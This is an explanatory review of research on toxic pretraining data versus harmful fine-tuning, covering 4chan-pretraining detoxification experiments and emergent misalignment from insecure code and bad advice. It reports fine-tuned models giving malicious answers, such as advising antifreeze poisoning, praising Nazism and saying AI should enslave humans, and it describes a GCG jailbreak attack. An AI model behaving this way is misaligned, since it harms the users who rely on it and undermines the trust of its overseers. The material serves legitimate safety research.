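# Why toxic text can help in pretraining yet harm in fine-tuning

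## The two findings and why they seem to conflict

Developers commonly filter abusive writing out of a language model's training data because they expect the model to reproduce what it is trained on. Two lines of experiments published in 2025 bear on that expectation, and their results seem to conflict. In one, including abusive text early in training made it easier to reduce the models' abusive output afterwards. In the other, a small set of bad examples at the end of training made a well-behaved assistant malicious, even on subjects the examples didn't cover.

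### From documents to an assistant

The longest stage is *pretraining*. Developers gather a huge body of documents by many authors, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss:

L = − Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of a document, and a term is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. To predict well, the model has to continue a physics lecture as the lecturer would and a flame war as its participants would. Researchers use the term *persona* for a character that the model can write as.

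Many developers add *midtraining*, a shorter stage with the same objective and more selective data. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Researchers sometimes do *continued pretraining*, in which they resume next-token training on plain documents after the main run has ended.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, which becomes its default persona. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on transcripts where the user's prompt and the assistant's reply are labeled, and preference training, which trains it on comparisons of better and worse replies. *Fine-tuning* here means further training an already trained model on a small dataset, usually pairs of prompts and replies.

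Fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective, often with one change. Each term of the sum gets a weight mₜ, equal to 1 for tokens in the reply and 0 for everything else:

L = − Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model still reads the prompt, but it isn't trained to write prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes masking user instructions in this way for the Bielik language model. Masking matters here because the effect of bad text depends on where it appears. The model learns an insult in a pretraining document as one more example of what people write, while a dangerous instruction in the *assistant turn*, the slot that holds the model's reply, directly trains it to answer that way.

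### The two findings

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. Models trained on more 4chan posts generally wrote more toxic text without correction, but they were also better at recognising toxicity. After a corrective step, models pretrained with a moderate amount of 4chan data wrote less toxic text than models pretrained on clean text alone.

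The fine-tuning result began with an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, by training models on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance.

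These results conflict if both are read as lessons about "bad data" in general. Wang and colleagues mention the pretraining result in one sentence of their literature review, using the word "paradoxically", and do not try to reconcile it with their own.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because bad data made the uncorrected model worse in both cases. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) had already found this effect when it continued the pretraining of GPT-2, an early language model, on toxic documents. The model's chance of producing at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts, starting from a harmless prompt, rose from 48% to 77%. Continued pretraining on non-toxic documents cut it to 23%. It remains to be explained why toxic pretraining makes later correction work better, and why brief fine-tuning on harmful data affects behavior so far beyond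 the subject of that data.

### Toxic text and harmful data

"Bad" also means different things in the two literatures. *Toxic text* is rude, hateful or abusive language, as scored by a toxicity classifier. Li and Gehman both used Perspective API, a widely used classifier whose definition of toxicity is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Harmful data* consists of examples whose content would hurt someone who relied on it, even if the wording is polite.

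Two invented examples show how much toxicity and harmfulness can differ. In the first, a forum user writes that anyone who drives a certain car is a brain-dead clown, and so is everybody defending it in the thread. This is toxic, but believing it won't injure anyone. In the second, a user asks why the carbon monoxide alarm keeps chirping, and the assistant gives a friendly answer that could kill a family: "Good question! That is nearly always dust on the sensor, so you can safely unplug the alarm for the winter."

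Most of the fine-tuning data in this debate resembles the alarm reply. In one of Wang and colleagues' real training examples, a user reports frequent nosebleeds after sitting in a sauna, and the reply calmly recommends a daily low-dose aspirin beforehand to thin the blood. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) collected 49 fine-tuning datasets from this literature, most of which contain wrong advice, wrong answers or insecure code. The exceptions include a set of openly evil replies and a set of scatological ones. But a toxicity filter would probably remove very little from the typical dataset.

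### What each side measures

To measure toxicity, researchers give a model the beginning of a text, let it write a continuation, and score the result with a classifier. Gehman and colleagues cut web sentences in half to make prompts, had models write up to 20 more tokens, and counted a continuation as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. Li and colleagues sampled 3,000 of these prompts and another 3,000 from ToxiGen, a set of benign and hateful statements about demographic groups. The classifier is easy to run and gives repeatable results, but Gehman and colleagues warn that such detectors rely heavily on swearwords and slurs, and overestimate toxicity in harmless sentences that mention a minority identity.

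Emergent misalignment has to be measured differently, because an answer can suggest murder politely. Quanta Magazine reports that when a user told the insecure-code model she had had enough of her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Researchers therefore ask open questions and have a second language model, the judge, grade the answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) prints the instructions given to its judge, which scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. The researchers drop answers with a coherence score of 50 or below and count the rest as misaligned if their alignment score is under 30. The *misalignment rate* is the share of misaligned answers.

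The coherence condition keeps the rate from rising whenever a model loses fluency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a judge tends to mark garbled text down for failing to reject harm. Other choices differ between studies. Wang and colleagues use a stricter grader, which counts only malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so their percentages can't be compared directly with those from the 30-and-50 rule.

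A misalignment rate of a few per cent after fine-tuning is not enough, on its own, to show that the harmfulness of the data was the cause. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on odd aesthetic preferences and on scatological preferences, and found that 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. Both rates are higher than the 4.0% another group had reported after training on insecure code.

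The two outcomes are different but related. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets. They graded abusive content, using prompts that invite insults or hate speech, separately from seven other kinds of misbehaviour. Average abusive output rose in seven of the eight models. The usual eight-question misalignment rate accounted for 76% of the variation in abusive content but only 28% of the variation in deception. Harmful fine-tuning seems to make models more abusive as well as more dangerous, though a judge scored the outputs here, not Perspective API.

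The typical experiments on the two sides compare as follows.

| | Toxic pretraining | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Pretraining, before there is an assistant | Fine-tuning, usually of a finished assistant |
| Amount of bad data | Up to several billion tokens | Typically a few thousand examples |
| Data share | Up to a quarter | Usually all of it |
| Author | Many anonymous forum users | A single assistant |
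| Format | Plain documents, loss on every token | Prompt and reply, loss often on the reply only |
| Outcome | Classifier's toxicity score for continuations | Judge's misalignment rate for answers |
| Moment of measurement | Before and after a corrective step | Mostly straight after the harmful training |

The two headline results differ in every row of the table and in the kind of bad text used, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

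### Candidate explanations

Bad text may affect models differently early and late in training. Li and colleagues argue that toxic pretraining gives a model an internal representation of toxicity that is less entangled with unrelated concepts. That would improve *steerability*, meaning how far a corrective step changes behaviour for a given loss of general ability. One such step is *activation steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while it generates text. By the time of fine-tuning, the model already has these concepts, and training may mostly change which of them it acts on. If so, the same documents, in the same format and at the same share of the training data, should do little lasting damage early and much more late. However, the order of safety training could also explain the difference, since it comes after the 4chan posts but before the insecure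 code.

**Data share.** The proportion of bad data may explain the difference. Forum posts were always a minority of the pretraining text, whereas a harmful fine-tuning set often contains only bad examples, so nothing in it pulls the model back towards good answers. If this explanation is right, mixing in enough good examples should prevent emergent misalignment, and pretraining on mostly toxic text should lose its benefit. The total amount of bad data cannot explain the difference, because fine-tuning does harm with far less of it. Six thousand replies of a few hundred tokens each come to a couple of million tokens, whereas Li and colleagues trained one model on more than five billion tokens of 4chan posts.

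A model learns how some people on 4chan write when it trains on their posts, but it learns something about the assistant when it trains on bad answers to users' questions. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas in pretraining, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious persona because this makes those answers more probable and so lowers the loss. The model then picks up that persona's other habits too. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) puts the idea as a question: "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on". For forum text the answer is a forum user, and training on it need not change the assistant.

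If this account is right, harmful text phrased as an assistant's answer to a user should do damage even inside plain pretraining documents, and forum posts should do less damage than bad advice even when they fill the assistant turn. If forum posts do just as much damage there, then the damage depends on the text being in the assistant turn, not on how it is phrased.

The two findings may also seem to conflict only because they were measured at different stages. Li and colleagues found their benefit after *detoxification*, a step that lowers the toxicity of a model's output, while the alarming figures for emergent misalignment come from models that nobody had yet tried to repair. When Wang and colleagues did try, a small amount of fine-tuning on good answers removed nearly all the misalignment they could measure. If the difference in measurement fully explains the apparent conflict, the two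 kinds of model should perform similarly when researchers give them the same tests at the same stages.

The existing experiments do not settle this, partly because their starting models differ so much. A model pretrained on clean web text still produces a fair amount of toxic language, so toxic pretraining followed by correction has room to improve on it. An ordinary GPT-4o almost never gives a misaligned answer to the standard questions, so they could hardly reveal an improvement even if harmful fine-tuning followed by repair produced one. The questions can also miss remaining damage. Dubiński and colleagues repaired insecure-code models until they passed the standard questions, but some of the misalignment came back when the models were asked to answer in a format resembling the code training.

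## Pretraining on 4chan posts

Developers adopted toxicity filters with little published evidence of how the filters affected their models. To measure the effects, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used Perspective API to score the toxicity of documents in C4, a large collection of web pages. They discarded documents above a chosen score and pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest, repeating this at five thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which discarded the least toxic 8% of the data.

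To test toxicity detection, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of hateful and harmless statements and checked how well it classified new ones. To test for toxic output, they gave each model harmless prompts from Gehman and colleagues and counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. They also tested the models on a broad set of question-answering tasks. The table shows detection and question-answering results as changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

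| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxicity detection | Toxic output from harmless prompts | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.4% | 49.6% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 41.8% | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | 40.3% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | 34.8% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | 30.0% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | 19.8% | −2.7% |

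Stricter filtering reduced the models' toxic output but also made them worse at recognising toxic text. The harshest filter more than halved toxic output. Detection scores fell unevenly, from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a collection of adversarial examples. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, and their two sets of detection scores for unfiltered C4 differ by as much as 1.9 points on a single test, so small differences on any one test mean little.

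Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models trained on toxicity-filtered data may have done worse at question answering because they had less data to learn from. But the strictest setting of their filter for low-quality pages discarded more than half of C4, and both question answering and toxicity detection improved slightly. Which pages are removed seems to matter more than how many. In the Pile, a second corpus they studied, books contained the most profanity and sexual content of any source and also some of the best writing, so a toxicity filter removes useful text along with the abuse.

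Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should use pretraining to build a model that recognises toxicity, since toxic output could be reduced later by other means. The researchers did not check whether such a model would be easier to correct.

### Adding toxic text to clean text

Li and colleagues ran that check by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus a growing amount of 4chan text. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) describes the dataset they drew on, which holds 134.5 million posts from three and a half years of 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. Moderators rarely step in on the board, and much of the slang is antisemitic.

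The share of 4chan posts rose from 0 to 25% in steps of five points, and Li and colleagues trained two models with different random seeds at each step. The total amount of text rose too, from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. (Those totals put the top share nearer 22% than 25%.)

Because the clean text stayed constant, this experiment avoided the main weakness of the filtering experiments, the loss of useful web pages. It varied the share of 4chan posts within a single training stage, but toxicity was not the only thing that changed. Models with more 4chan posts also trained on more text overall, and on more short, slangy, argumentative posts about politics. No comparison model trained on the same number of tokens from a polite forum.

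Adding 4chan posts had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.8% when it made up 20% of the training data, and 31.4% when it made up 25%. For this comparison, Li and colleagues used models with the same total number of training tokens. Average scores on eight other benchmarks stayed between 0.51 and 0.52.

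### Superposition and entanglement

The way language models store concepts gave Li and colleagues a reason to expect toxic text to help. At each layer, a model turns its input into a list of numbers, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Olmo-1B's space has about a thousand dimensions, but the model has to represent far more concepts than that, so the directions can't all be at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, networks fit the concepts in by representing unrelated ones with overlapping directions.

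Overlap causes trouble when someone tries to edit a concept. Suppose that v is the direction for toxicity and u is the direction for something harmless, such as religion, and that both have length 1. Steering away from toxicity replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the push. The part of the activation that lies along u then changes by −α(u · v). If the cosine u · v is 0.8, removing ten units of toxicity also removes eight units of religion, and the model may start to write badly about churches. If the cosine is 0.1, it loses only one unit.

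Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest absolute cosine with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

The entanglement measure uses the absolute value because two opposite directions interfere with each other as much as two identical ones. Three directions spaced evenly around a circle each have an entanglement of 0.5.

They argue that because toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, the model's representation of it overlaps with those of more common concepts. Strongly suppressing toxicity then damages those concepts too. In their account, a model trained on more toxic text learns a more separate direction for toxicity, so the same suppression does less damage to other concepts.

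Li and colleagues tested the step about rarity in a toy model, a tiny transformer with only four internal dimensions. Its training data came from three generators of sequences (cyclic Markov chains), each of which could produce four distinct sequences. The model had to fit twelve features into four dimensions, so the largest entanglement was geometrically bound to be at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. The researchers made one generator rarer than the other two and trained ten models at each level of rarity. When that generator was rarest, its sequences were more entangled than the rest. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the average of the other features, around 0.8.

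So in the toy model, additional data makes a rare feature as clean as the others, but no cleaner. Outside the toy setting, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a related pattern for facts. A relation such as country to capital is more likely to have a linear representation when the paired names often occur together in the pretraining data. This is a correlation, and it concerns facts rather than abusive language, but it makes the link between frequency and clean directions more believable.

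### What the probes found

In the real models, Li and colleagues used probes instead of measuring entanglement itself, which would require knowing the directions of many other features. A probe is a simple linear classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations, here whether human annotators had marked a ToxiGen statement as toxic. They trained one probe for each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, using 8,960 statements split four to one between training and validation.

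The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More heads in the 4chan model also reached high accuracy, which matters because the steering method acts only on the most accurate heads. In a looser check, Li and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model.

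This is decent evidence that the 4chan model represents toxicity more clearly, but weaker evidence about entanglement, because a classifier can separate toxic from harmless text very well along a direction that still overlaps with other concepts. The statistical test also treats heads as its sample. Heads in one network are not independent, so the narrow interval doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs. The comparison uses the 25% model, although the models that were easiest to correct had only about 10%.

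### Steering the models

Researchers had changed activations to reduce toxicity before. Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust a model's hidden states as it writes, on GPT-2. It cut the chance that a harmless prompt would get a toxic continuation from 48% to 17%, but each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced a simpler form of activation steering, which changes only selected attention heads and was originally meant to make models more truthful.

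Li and colleagues used the same technique to reduce toxicity. They steered 30 of the model's 384 heads at three strengths and measured how much this harmed its language modeling by the cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, averaged per token. A loss of 2.60 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 13 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.88 to a choice among about 18. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100.

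| Model and correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
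| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model. It scores 49.50 on ToxiGen against the clean model's 41.40, and the gap on RealToxicityPrompts is larger. Weak steering reverses the order, lowering the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 16.25 and the clean model's only to 36.30, at nearly the same loss. Even strong steering doesn't bring the clean model down to 16.25, and it raises the loss far more. Weak steering of the 4chan model also beat two methods that add toxicity labels to the pretraining text.

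The prompting results are less dramatic but perhaps more informative, because prompting involves no probes or chosen directions. Li and colleagues instructed the models to keep their output respectful and free of toxic content. On RealToxicityPrompts, this barely changed the clean model's score (31.15 to 31.00) but lowered the 4chan model's score from 46.08 to 24.84. Such an instruction can only work if the model has some representation of what toxic content is.

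### The low point near 10%

With steering, ToxiGen toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then climbed again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Two opposing effects probably explain this. Toxic text improves the model's representation of toxicity, but this benefit should shrink once the concept is no longer rare. It also makes the model more likely to produce toxic text, so steering has more to correct. Li and colleagues describe 10% as the best value for a small model trained on a small corpus. They don't derive it from theory, and they tell developers to find their own value by experiment.

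A similar curve appeared when they corrected the models by further training, whether with supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data or with direct preference optimization (DPO).

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
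| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

With supervised fine-tuning, pretraining on 10% 4chan posts gives a benefit of about two points, which could easily be noise with only two seeds per setting. With DPO, the benefit is 11 points on ToxiGen and nearly 17 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the loss differs by 0.02. The best share is less clear than it looks from the steering curve, since 10% and 15% give almost the same scores.

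It is unclear why DPO gains so much more. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model only good replies to imitate, whereas DPO also gives it worse ones to move away from. A model may make better use of that contrast if it already represents what is wrong with the worse replies, but Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. The DPO result still matters for their case because it doesn't depend on steering along a line.

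### Testing the claim

The claim that toxic pretraining gives a better trade-off holds easily on ToxiGen, but on RealToxicityPrompts it depends on steering strength. With weak steering, the 4chan model scores 20.09 at a loss of 2.65. The clean model needs medium steering to reach about the same score (20.41), at a loss of 2.72, so the 4chan model has a modest advantage. With medium steering, the 4chan model scores 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model under strong steering scores 13.33 at 2.88. Linear interpolation between the clean model's medium and strong settings gives a score of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, so the two models are level there. The 4chan model can reach 7.11, but only at a loss of 3.23, and Li and colleagues did not steer the clean model that hard.

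The claim holds on this benchmark with DPO. After DPO, the model pretrained with 10% 4chan posts scores 13.02 at a loss of 2.73, while the clean model scores about 20 when steered to a similar loss.

Results may differ between the benchmarks because ToxiGen's statements are about demographic groups that the 4chan board often discusses. Li and colleagues also trained their probes on ToxiGen. If the steering directions came from those probes, RealToxicityPrompts is the fairer test of whether the correction generalises.

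The losses also fit the entanglement explanation less well than the toxicity scores do. If the 4chan model had a more separate direction for toxicity, a push of a given size should damage its general ability less. But medium steering raised its loss by 0.23, against 0.12 for the clean model, and strong steering by 0.61, against 0.28. These results don't refute the explanation, because the same nominal strength may push two models by different amounts, but they leave it less well established than the practical benefit.

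The 10% model was trained on roughly 2 billion more tokens than the clean one, about 11% more. Li and colleagues checked at equal token counts that this did not distort the MMLU scores, but they report no such check for toxicity after correction. Slightly longer training seems unlikely to explain a 20-point difference on ToxiGen, particularly as the 4chan model is no better at predicting ordinary web text (2.62 against 2.60). The kind of text added is a more plausible alternative explanation. Forum arguments might teach a model something about hostile conversation that C4 lacks, whether or not the posts are abusive, and only a comparison with civil forum posts could rule that out.

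Li and colleagues also tried to break the models' defences with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text which, added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. Without steering it succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, and the paper takes the gap as a sign that toxic pretraining can harden a model against attack. In numbers of requests, that is 92 against 77. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

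√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.385 × 0.615 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The observed gap of 7.5 points is about 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to 17. A gap of this size would turn up fairly often by chance. A comparison request by request might be more sensitive, since both models faced the same kind of attack, but there is a further problem: strong steering had damaged the 4chan model more (3.23 against 2.88), and a model that writes worse may also fail to produce harmful answers for that reason.

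### Toxicity and knowledge at larger scale

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the 4chan experiment with larger models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also varied the pretraining data, but with text about AI systems and their behavior. At least one developer still filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing "not safe for work" content from the pretraining corpus, a category that only partly overlaps with toxic text.

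Larger experiments with other kinds of unwanted text help show where the finding applies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models lacked the knowledge and withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore it. This result seems to challenge any reading of Li and colleagues as an argument against filtering in general. However, O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. Those models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few bad examples could still mislead them.

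O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative explanation that distinguishes knowledge from propensities. A dangerous laboratory procedure consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, and a model that never read them can't easily work them out. Rudeness needs no special facts, because a model can assemble an insult from words it learned in novels and news reports. Filtering therefore can't make a model incapable of insults, and some familiarity with abuse may help it avoid them. This explanation fits both sets of results, although O'Brien and colleagues did not vary the amount of toxic text themselves.

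Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, more directly tested the worry that a model can't learn to handle a subject it has never seen. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version they removed whole medical documents from the training data, and in another they replaced only the medical words and phrases with a placeholder. They then trained the models to chat, and later to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones.

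The model that had seen placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents did badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So removing a subject from a corpus can make later training easier or harder, depending on the method.

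Rathi and Radford consider their findings consistent with the 4chan result because a model can refuse medical questions just by detecting words it never trained on. This doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in an abusive sentence also occur in harmless ones, and whether a sentence is abusive depends on how the words combine. A further test supports their explanation. Their filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model could, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, because both subjects were unfamiliar to them.

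Developers may not need toxic pretraining data to give a model a separable concept of toxicity. *CausalDetox* (2026) describes fine-tuning 18 attention heads of LLaMA-3-8B to concentrate toxicity in them. This lowered the ToxiGen score from 0.250 to 0.220 on a scale of 0 to 1, and adding steering lowered it to 0.169. Steering also reduces fluency partly because it is applied constantly, as Li and colleagues did. In the experiments in *GAPS* (2026), methods that steer only when the text so far looks toxic preserved fluency better than constant steering at the same level of toxicity. These methods have to recognise toxic text before they act, so they might work well on a model pretrained on some 4chan data, but that combination remains untested.

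Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, take the opposite approach to Li and colleagues. They estimate which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppress their influence during training. A model trained this way should start out less toxic, but so did the clean Olmo models, so this wouldn't contradict the 4chan result. It would be more useful to give this model and one pretrained on 4chan posts the same DPO training and measure which ends up less toxic.

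## Fine-tuning on insecure code and bad advice

Experiments on emergent misalignment, unlike those with 4chan posts, mostly vary the content of an assistant's replies and what it implies about whoever wrote them. They usually keep the training stage, the request-and-reply format and the share of harmful examples in the data (100%) the same, so they can't show which of these three makes fine-tuning more dangerous than pretraining. But they give a fairly detailed picture of what the model learns.

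### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in a February 2025 preprint. Their Nature paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), restated the main results and added new experiments. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each reply contained only code with a security hole, and neither the user nor the assistant mentioned the flaw. For example, a reply might paste whatever a visitor types into a search box straight into a database command, which lets an attacker read the whole database.

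The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

The 20% figure applies only to those eight questions and that model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a rate of 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The rate on the eight questions rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, while weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini hardly changed.

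The insecure-code model usually went on refusing harmful requests, yet it gave malicious answers to innocent ones. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a comparison model to comply with harmful requests, and it did so without becoming broadly misaligned. These results suggest that the misalignment is not just a loss of the habit of refusing. An anonymous referee had raised that possibility in the *Peer Review File* that Nature released with the paper, noting that earlier work had traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. Betley and colleagues replied that their test questions were harmless, so there was nothing to refuse.

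The effect does not require code. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, then removed that instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting lists. Numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often in the lists. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when the test questions resembled the training prompts in form. Fine-tuning on lists from a model given no instruction, or told to be helpful, produced almost no misaligned answers.

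### The teaching control

The most informative comparison kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a security class. The code still appeared in the assistant turn and made up the same share of the data. Models trained on this version did not become misaligned in the way the original models did.

So harmful content in the assistant turn is not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's perceived intent matters. Someone who writes insecure code for a security class is doing as asked, but giving the same code to an unsuspecting customer is careless or malicious.

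A little probability makes the reasoning clearer. Suppose the model could be writing as a careful character c or a malicious character m. After a request q and a reply r, the odds between them become

P(m | q, r) / P(c | q, r) = [P(m) / P(c)] × [P(r | q, m) / P(r | q, c)]

if the request alone favours neither. Let a malicious programmer leave a hole in half of all ordinary jobs and a careful one in 1% (these numbers are invented). One insecure reply to an ordinary request then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If the user asked for a vulnerable program, both characters would supply it, the last factor is close to 1, and the odds hardly move. Fine-tuning doesn't calculate these odds, but writing as a malicious character lowers the loss on the ordinary requests and gains almost nothing on the teaching requests.

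The referee in the *Peer Review File* thought this overstated what the model understands. A teaching request might be a strong, benign cue that overrides what the code would otherwise teach, without the model perceiving any deceit. Betley and colleagues responded by citing studies with bad advice in other fields and the character-like features that Wang and colleagues had found inside GPT-4o. This evidence doesn't directly address the objection, because none of it involves a teaching request. The control does establish that the request changes what a model generalises from the same code. "Intent" is a reasonable name for the difference, but the experiment would give the same result if the model were responding to a simpler cue.

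The contrast may also depend on the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the teaching versions 4.5 to 8.0%, so the difference ran in the opposite direction. Only a more sensitive measurement showed the expected difference. For 69% of the groups of test prompts, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the teaching version did. But a first step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed harder than either. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* suggests that the best current explanation is that models infer malicious intent, and adds that weak models would be unlikely to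 manage such an inference. That would fit the smaller model's result, but the result could also come from having too few misaligned answers to compare.

### Bad advice, with and without safety training

Wang and colleagues tested how far the effect extends beyond insecure code. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question they generated a correct reply, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong replies made it broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did, while fine-tuning on the correct replies did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank.

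Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, partly because obviously wrong advice made some answers absurd or satirical, which the grader counted as incoherent. The result still makes it unlikely that crude wording drives the effect. However, a language model wrote all of this advice, and human-written mistakes gave much less clear results.

To test whether harmful fine-tuning simply undoes earlier safety training, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never been trained to refuse requests, on bad advice. Before this fine-tuning, the model had a misalignment score of 7%, mostly from a few specific faults such as suggesting suicide to people who had asked for help with a problem. The bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary GPT-4o.

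Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It answered every question with code, so they placed each test question inside a small web application for the model to complete. They also raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 to exclude harmless answers that merely contained insecure code. The base model still gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while a base model trained on secure code did not. Insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart in this setting. For example, one answer was a script that displays "join my cult" in a pop-up, which is both insecure code and an alarming message.

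Together, these results rule out the idea that emergent misalignment is only the loss of safety training. They don't show what fine-tuning on ordinary documents would do, because even the base model was fine-tuned on requests paired with replies. Six thousand such pairs are enough to suggest that someone is writing the replies and what that person is like.

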